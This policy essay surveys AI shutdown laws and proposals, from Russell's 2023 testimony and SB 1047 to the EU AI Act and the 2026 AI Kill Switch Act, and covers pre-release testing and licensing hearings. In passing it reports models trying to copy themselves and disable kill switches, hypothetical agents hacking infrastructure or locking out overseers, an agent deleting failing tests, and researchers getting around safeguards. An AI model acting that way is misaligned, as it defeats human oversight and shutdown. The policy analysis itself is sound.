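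Regulators could ask for such a comparison without another amendment to the AI Act. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the Commission's guidelines are to address how Articles 8 to 15 apply, including the stop button requirement. The guidelines could recommend the comparison for any system that learns from records of its own interruptions, while other systems would need only the stop button.

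## Laws on who may shut an AI system down

Suppose a company runs a powerful model on its own servers and sells access to it, and an agent that a customer built on the model starts breaking into a water company's computers. The company has shutdown capability if one of its engineers can cut the agent off. An official has shutdown authority if they can order the engineer to do so. Neither ensures that the agent will accept being stopped.

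A law can require developers to build in a way to shut an AI system down without giving the government authority to order its use, or grant that authority without ensuring that a shutdown is technically possible. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch with no technical means behind it "a declaration rather than a control". If the law requires only the technical means, the company still decides whether to use them, and it loses money by stopping. The model may also interfere with a shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that advanced models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch.

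Companies can already buy some of this capability. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to reach other systems, and the block works without the agent's cooperation. It would probably not help the water company if the agent was already using passwords it had stolen there.

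### Stuart Russell's kill switch

On 25 July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At the start of the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chair, Richard Blumenthal, lists dangers including an AI device "that is, in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". He was worried that the system itself would be disposed to resist shutdown, although a model could learn to do so without anyone programming it to.

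Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, proposed a "kill switch" and a rule requiring its use whenever a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also wanted the government to recall systems that broke the rules, for anything from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. Later in the hearing he argued that recalls would increase spending on safety research, because a company that could not prove its system would never repeat the violation might go out of business.

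*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) proposed a more exact version of the switch, called a "termination obligation". Providers would need a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system, along with any copies or other active software "created by that system". They would have to use it when they detected certain conditions, such as self-replication. Russell took the idea from guidelines drawn up in 2018 by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. Under those guidelines, an institution had to terminate a system once human control was no longer possible. Russell's version is easier to apply because engineers can detect self-replication more readily than they can determine that control has become impossible.

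The obligation specifies who must be able to stop which AI systems, and under what conditions. It doesn't name an official who could order a system stopped, so the provider would judge whether the conditions had been met. Russell did, however, separately ask for a new regulatory agency.

Blumenthal's first question after the opening statements was about elections. Six weeks later he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for AI legislation that left out the termination obligation. The outline called for "safety brakes" in high-risk uses, but its examples were telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for human review, which would not stop a system. Microsoft had been using the phrase in a different sense since May 2023, for a means of slowing or stopping AI that controls infrastructure. Its president, Brad Smith, compared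 the idea to a circuit breaker when he testified to the same subcommittee that September.

### "Full shutdown" in California

Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was the first major American attempt to write a shutdown capability into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing-power threshold. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", write down the conditions under which it would use that capability, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

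In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. Companies renting out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

Under the bill, developers decided whether to shut down their models unless a court intervened. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law and ask a court for an injunction, which might have included an order to stop a model.

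Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, and business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it in committee. Much of the debate about shutdown concerned developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The version Wiener introduced defined shutdown to include copies and derivatives on any computer in a person's custody or control, and some of these developers feared they would be responsible for copies on other people's computers. In *Fortune* that August, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who later helped lead Governor Newsom's advisory group, wrote that a mandatory kill switch would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that someone could delete. Wiener replied that the duty ended where the developer's control ended, and the final definition makes this explicit.

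The narrower definition of a full shutdown was fair to open developers, who can't stop copies running on other people's computers. But it also excluded the case Russell had described, in which a model copies itself onto servers that its developer doesn't control. The developer could have met the shutdown duty while that copy kept running. Other parts of the bill, on preventing critical harm, might still have applied, and the clause on computing clusters might have covered a copy on a large enough cluster. Wiener could have kept such copies within the definition by excluding only those that the developer had deliberately released.

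Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He did not specifically object to the shutdown clause, but Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, has no such clause.

### Once the weights are out

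A model's weights are its parameters, stored in a file. While the file is only on the developer's servers, users send questions to those servers and get answers back, so the developer can cut off every user by shutting down the servers.

Suppose the developer publishes the file instead. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Someone in Lyon downloads it and disconnects from the internet. She can still run the model, because that means doing arithmetic with the numbers in the file, which doesn't require the developer. The developer may not know that she has a copy. If it deletes the original from its website, she still has hers and can post it somewhere else.

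The developer could ship the model with software that requests permission from a central server before each answer, but the user in Lyon can load the same weights into other software that doesn't. She can also train the model a little further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Bengio warned the senators in 2023 that this kind of retraining cost little compared with the $100 million or so needed to train a model in the first place. As an immediate remedy, he proposed that governments prevent companies from releasing more large pretrained models.

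Someone can still stop particular copies. If the user in Lyon rents a cloud server, the cloud company can close her account, provided it knows what she is running. A copy on her own hardware is harder to stop. In his written testimony, Russell called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible" and proposed making computers check each program before running it. At first, the check might only confirm that an authorised producer had signed the program. Eventually, each program would include a proof that it is safe. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, which Axios calls the "ultimate kill switch".

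On new machines, either method would restore the ability to shut a model down after release, but chips already in use have no such check. Whoever issued the licences could also stop a great deal of computing unrelated to any dangerous model. Russell himself said that the change would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users.

### Powers that governments already have

In June 2026 the US government showed it could shut down a model without any law written for the purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had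 found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls within three weeks.

*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's criticism that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. The right to appeal is also weak, because the export-control statute exempts orders made under it from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. A company could still bring a constitutional claim.

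Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that refuses, by up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission authority to have a model shut down, whereas Article 14 requires a stop button, and only for high-risk systems.

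The United Kingdom has no legal power designed for stopping an AI model. The business committee's *Guardrails for growth* lists this as a gap. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber-security regulation. It would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to take proportionate steps when a threat to their systems endangers national security. A minister might use this power to make a data centre isolate the machines running a dangerous model. The direction would apply to the data centre, not the model's owner, who could move the model to a data centre abroad. In an extreme case, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse after 30 days.

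American state legislators have also considered shutdown requirements for AI in infrastructure. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly limits the state's power to restrict computing. As introduced, it would also have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version requires a risk management policy instead. The original duty was one of the more practical proposals of its kind, because a power station's operator can disconnect a model from the controls even if nobody can stop it running elsewhere.

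### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would create both the capability and the authority to shut an AI system down. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill dies and someone must introduce it again.

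The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered system as one developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at the market price of American cloud computing. This test closely resembles the one in SB 1047. A company is covered if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial providers are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update both definitions every year.

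Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop the system from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

In their press release, the sponsors also say that developers would have to be able to "throttle" a system, or slow it down. But the bill only requires the department to consider throttling when it writes the rule, along with other graduated measures such as disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version, so the department could leave it out.

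Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. If the department determined that one had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

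A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives customers no right of their own to appeal and sets no expiry date for orders.

| Text | Who must be able to stop what | Who can order a stop | Grounds | Appeal |
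|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal, 2023 | Providers: a system and the copies it makes | Not specified | Break-ins, self-replication | Not specified |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers: training, models and derivatives they control | A court, if the attorney general sues | Violations that cause or threaten serious harm | Higher courts |
| Commerce export order, June 2026 | No such duty | Commerce Department | National security | Very limited |
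| AI Act, Article 93 (law) | No such duty in this article | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | EU courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Large commercial operators: covered systems | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court |

Under the bill, a company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the capability and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. A company earning the minimum $500 million a year from the system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would ruin it. One earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might make more by paying the fine than by complying. An injunction would probably deter that company more, and the department could refer the case to the attorney general to seek one.

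The bill does little about released weights. Lieu said in August that as written it would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change such a model however they like once a company has released it. His claim was slightly overstated, since the bill could cover a large cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's open model, for the copies on its own servers. When the department updates the definitions, it must also consider how companies make weights available, so it might include more open-weight models later.

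### What the sponsors credit

The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two incidents as reasons for the bill. These are the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the export order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The release also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, and quotes five advocacy groups. It mentions no hearing or witness.

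However, the Hugging Face breach can't explain the whole text. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, and OpenAI didn't disclose its models' part in the breach until 21 July. The breach may still have influenced the sponsors' timing. The export order fits the dates better, since it came a month before the stamp.

The advocacy groups may have had a larger part in the bill than the press release shows, although public support for a bill doesn't prove that a group helped write it. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that governments need their own switches because a regulator might have to stop several companies' systems at once. The bill's emergency authority partly meets that demand, through a separate order to each company.

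The bill's wording shows little sign of Russell's testimony. "Kill switch" was a common phrase years before he used it, and it appears only in the bill's title. The bill omits the most distinctive parts of his proposal, the duty to stop a system's copies and the shutdown trigger for self-replication. Its closest provision treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control.

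### The critics

A commentary in CyberScoop objects that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will find. The comparison is only partly right, because the bill would let the department issue an order to the company without giving it direct access to the company's servers, and a company that hosts its own model can already turn it off. Still, an intruder who gained control of a well-organised shutdown system could cut off every hospital and bank that used the model.

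The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A shutdown capability that relied on those passwords would be useless. The bill doesn't require the capability to work against a model that resists, though the department could include that in its rule or its voluntary standards. Testing would have to include a model that tried to interfere, because a test with a cooperative model would show only that the shutdown works when nothing resists it.

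In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) objected that lawmakers had left three matters "dangerously unclear": who can order a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu's general defence, from July, was that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The bill supplies a process but covers some of the three matters better than others.

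The bill is clearest about who may order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security may do so after consulting two other officials, without asking a judge first. Skipping the judge saves time, which is a good reason to do it if an AI agent is attacking a water company. But the Secretary serves a president who may have quarrels with AI companies, so misuse is plausible. According to TechRound, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic's speech when it tried to blacklist the company earlier in 2026. The bill does not make shutdown orders expire automatically. Ending them after, say, seven days unless a court extended them would reduce the danger of misuse and still let the Secretary act quickly.

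The bill is less clear about what an order would shut off. In the water company's case, suspending one customer's account might be enough. The bill allows that, but it also allows the department to stop the model for all 40,000 businesses. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown would do. The department must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule, but not when it issues an order. A sensible official would think of the hospitals anyway, but SB 1047 explicitly required such disruption to be considered at the time of shutdown.

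Under the bill, a covered incident can justify an order to stop an AI system. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill therefore treats a system's tendency to resist shutdown as a reason to stop it, but doesn't require developers to train models that accept being stopped.

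The last category has no minimum level of harm. If a programmer asks an agent to fix software and it deletes the failing tests instead, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal. On a literal reading, the company would have to report this within 15 days, and the department could order a proportionate response. Agents do things like this often enough that reports of minor incidents could make the serious ones hard to find.

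The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest, because the department can issue an order only after it determines that an incident has occurred. If officials learned that a model could help someone attack the electricity grid, and nothing had yet gone wrong, the bill would give them no power to stop it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) nevertheless describes a power over models that the government "deems too dangerous". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups backing the bill, said it would let the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

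Because of this limit, the bill may not cover either of the sponsors' examples. The June export order followed the discovery of a weakness in a model's safeguards, and a weakness that researchers find in a test is probably not a covered incident, so the Commerce Department might have to use export law again. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

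A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent left the test environment, because the bill defines red teaming as testing in a controlled environment. One of the models involved was also already on sale. The argument might well succeed, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the department can update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of covered incidents. Congress could settle the point by excluding only conduct that stays within the test environment.

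## Testing, red teaming and licensing

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident, whereas other proposals are meant to identify dangers before a company releases a model. American senators heard most of these other proposals on one morning in May 2023, when the head of OpenAI asked the government to license companies like his. Congress has not passed any of them, and the main bill that followed no longer includes licensing.

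An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail or cause harm. An audit is an independent check, based on information from evaluations and red teaming, of whether a company or a model meets a stated standard. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. Of the four, only licensing lets an authority stop a release because of that information, by refusing or withdrawing the licence.

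### What 300 refusals prove

Suppose a company tests whether its chatbot will write code for breaking into a bank's computers. Its testers ask 300 times, and the model refuses every time. As with the 300 presses of the warehouse robot's stop button, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 100, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, because a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300 requests. If users made a million such requests a year, the model might comply with 10,000 of them.

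The same arithmetic helps an attacker, who can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers' requests resemble the attackers'. Rewording one request 300 times is closer to running one trial than 300. A red team helps because it looks for approaches that nobody put in the test. But it doesn't measure how common weaknesses are, so one success in 2,000 attempts by experts is a poor guide to how often other people will succeed.

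Refusals also show only what the model tends to do, not whether it could write the code. Working code would prove that it can, while a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. For example, a model with a 10 per cent chance of solving each of 40 hacking exercises at the first attempt will solve four on average. If the testers allow the same model ten attempts at each exercise, the chance of solving it rises to 65 per cent, and the model will solve about 26. Better instructions or extra software might raise the score again, and the testers can't try everything that users will think of after the release.

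### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held its first AI hearing less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI systems; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, according to the committee's transcript of his opening statement. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, with outside red teams, before releasing it.

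Blumenthal asked first about independent laboratories that would give each model a scorecard or "nutrition label". Altman liked the idea and said independent audits were very important. Marcus agreed but warned that a model may have memorised the answers to a test if the questions were also in its training data, and nobody outside the company can check because the data are secret. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, but had seen 50 of them before and got all of those right, it scored only 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, on the new ones. So Marcus wanted scientists to know what went into the models.

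John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the most specific proposals by asking each witness for two or three rules they would make as "queen or king for a day". Montgomery began with transparency, and Kennedy interrupted her several times to ask what she meant. She wanted Congress to define the highest-risk uses of AI and require companies to assess the impact of those uses.

Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and more money for safety research. Altman proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would check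 the results.

Altman and Marcus agreed on most of this but differed on what a developer should have to prove. Altman proposed that the regulator set tests that a model must pass. Marcus told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the developer should make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, for qualified outsiders to judge. His approach works better when tests cannot establish that a model is safe. For example, a developer that cannot prove its model is unable to write hacking code could show how it monitors users and how quickly it cuts off those who try to get such code. But outsiders need time and expertise to judge a safety case, and two panels might disagree about the same one.

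Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. Altman and Marcus told him they supported an agency. IBM's Montgomery said she didn't think there should be one, but when Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she said "some of them, potentially, yes". The law firm Akin Gump's summary (2023) records her opposition to an agency but leaves out the partial yes. She later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised monitoring body, so IBM's opposition was softer than Graham made it look.

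IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Hirono objected that people could ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. Her objection is strong for a general chatbot, because its maker doesn't know what each customer will do with it, but weaker for a product with one purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

Hirono also could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for all of AI. Altman told her licensing was meant for models much more powerful than those of the time. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, then asked which capabilities should trigger a licence. Altman gave as examples influencing people's behaviour or beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. The first example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier that morning he had told Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate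 and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, so the example might already have applied to GPT-4.

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked how a company decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman said that beyond a minimum standard, OpenAI relied on releasing systems while they were still fairly weak, so that people could find their limits. This makes some statistical sense, because a laboratory will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. The public will find it within days, but the failure will also harm some of them. As a compromise, Marcus suggested releasing a system to a million or ten million people before a hundred million.

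Hawley asked about an open letter Marcus had signed, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman preferred audits, red teaming and safety standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Nobody asked how a model could be tested against those standards before it was trained. Before training, a regulator could test the previous model or review the company's plans and security, but it would have to wait for results from the new model.

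Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade and that existing law had gaps. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that the companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

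### The licence in the 2023 framework

In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that Congress might need to create an agency "to license AI software". On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for legislation, and Blumenthal said he hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

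The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, in AGORA's copy, first proposes that an independent oversight body license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

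The framework's licence and audits resemble Altman's proposal at the hearing, and its high-risk uses resemble Montgomery's. It would also let people sue AI companies, as Hawley wanted, and its conflict-of-interest rules address his complaint about captured agencies.

But the senators' licence differed from the one Altman had described. Their framework named GPT-4, which was already on sale, whereas Altman had wanted licences for later models. It also required a company to have a testing programme but set no test that a model must pass. A company could run excellent tests, discover that its model helps people make weapons, and still meet the condition. The oversight body would presumably object, but the framework has no rule for that case.

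### Former staff on testing

The detailed proposal had still not appeared a year later, when the subcommittee heard from people who had left the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) lists this hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives" (17 September 2024), as the last in a series of six.

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, cited a test result OpenAI had reported days earlier, that its new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He said a developer that tested less rigorously might miss such an ability. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some of the tests, but said it had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigour. *The Washington Post* had reported that July that OpenAI squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week, compared with the six months Altman had described for GPT-4.

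Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called for research on how to measure what AI systems can do, and for a profession of outside auditors. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth and that many of the solutions were already in their own proposals.

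The former staff could describe how a company behaves when testing delays a product, a question Altman's proposals had left open. Testing for only a week gives a company fewer chances to find a dangerous ability, and it can still truthfully announce that it found none. Outside testers have less reason to hurry, although those who depend on the company for access or fees may still have some.

### The 2025 bill

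Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. The bill replaces the licence with a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons.

Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that did not comply could not release the model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The department would test the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and scheming, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would also arrange tests by independent outsiders "to the extent feasible". It would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways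 to contain them.

The bill doesn't set a pass mark. If the red team made a model write working attack code on 200 attempts out of 300, the department would put this in its report, and the developer could release the model the next day. The developer wouldn't even have to wait for the results. Licensing remains only in a plan that the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress within 360 days, which must recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements" and other forms of oversight based on the test results.

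There is a reasonable argument for testing before licensing. In 2023 nobody could tell Ossoff exactly which capabilities should require a licence, and a year of classified tests would give Congress some evidence for deciding. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the bill as a foundation for later governance. In the meantime, though, a company could release a model that the government had just found to be dangerous. The department might prevent this by repeatedly asking for more material, since a developer can't release a model until it has supplied what was requested, but the bill would then become a licensing system that Congress had not openly voted for.

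S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, the only action listed in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Its programme could still pass as part of a long draft bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, one title of which has nearly identical section headings.

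The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would revive licensing, but for outside assessors rather than developers. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire one of these assessors, who would report at least every six months and refer any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

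| Proposal | What needs a licence | Testing | Possible result of a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Work on models above a capability threshold | Set tests and outside audits | No release |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Companies making advanced general models or high-risk ones | The company's own programme, open to audit | Not specified |
| S. 2938, 2025 (pending) | Nothing, unless Congress later adopts the Secretary's plan | Department of Energy | A report and recommendations |
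| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (pending) | The outside assessors | Licensed assessors | Suspension, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |

By September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft bill that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The next day, Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Congress had no consensus, and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a role for federal testing (Roll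 Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

### Article 55 of the AI Act

The European Union requires providers of some AI models to test them by law, but does not require them to obtain a licence. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

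In the EU AI Act, "adversarial testing" means much the same as red teaming, so legislators adopted the concept with its technical meaning largely intact. The European Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament approved amendments that mentioned model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts". Altman testified five days later, so the Senate hearing cannot have been the source. The full Parliament adopted the amendments in June. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, and the negotiators reached a compromise in December.

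That compromise weakened the role of independent experts. Article 55 does not mention them, and Recital 114, which creates no duty, mentions "internal or independent external testing" where appropriate. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 partly restored their role. Companies that sign it agree to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

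A provider must tell the Commission when a model meets the test for systemic risk, but does not need permission to release it. The Commission can then test the model itself under Article 92, and can demand access to the source code if necessary. If the results are bad enough, it can have the model restricted or withdrawn under Article 93. The Commission therefore has the power that S. 2938 would withhold from the Department of Energy, but will probably use it only after the model's public release.

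### The AI Safety Institute's access

In Britain, the dispute has been about whether official testers could get access to the models at all. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government launched its AI Safety Institute, and several leading companies made a legally non-binding agreement that governments should be able to test their models before release.

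By the spring of 2024 the press was reporting that some companies had not given the institute that access. In its final report on 28 May 2024, the committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It recommended that the next government name any developer that had refused access and publish the reasons. Publicity might embarrass a company into cooperating, but the committee did not propose giving the institute a legal right of access.

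Access did improve. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the government has not introduced the legislation it promised in July 2024, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still has no legal right of access. A company can therefore decide how long the testers get and which version they see. Testers who get a week instead of the two months they wanted will make fewer attempts, so a clean result will be even weaker evidence than usual.

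### Who gains from a licence

When the leading company asks the government to license its industry, people are bound to suspect its motives. If a licence cost $20 million in staff, tests and legal advice, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion a year and half at a start-up with $40 million. At the 2023 hearing, when Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the dangers of an agency, Marcus warned of rules that looked like action but achieved little except to "keep out the little players". Altman had just told Welch that regulation tends to impose burdens that a company like OpenAI can handle and a smaller one cannot.

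Altman answered that small companies should be exempt. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. This deals with most of the objection, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford $20 million more, so the licence would seldom stop them.

The exemption works less well for a start-up that is catching up, which would need its first licence at about the time it became a serious competitor. A year's delay at that point could ruin it. Fixed deadlines and government-funded tests would help. The objection also applied more strongly to the 2023 framework than to Altman's proposal, because the framework covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition, where small companies compete, and had no exemption for them.

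Altman later changed his mind, which complicates the claim that he wanted a licence to protect OpenAI. On 8 May 2025 he returned to the Senate for the first time in two years and warned against regulation that would slow American companies down in the race with China (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). According to a news report quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he called proposals to require developers to vet their systems before release "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted the change in stance.

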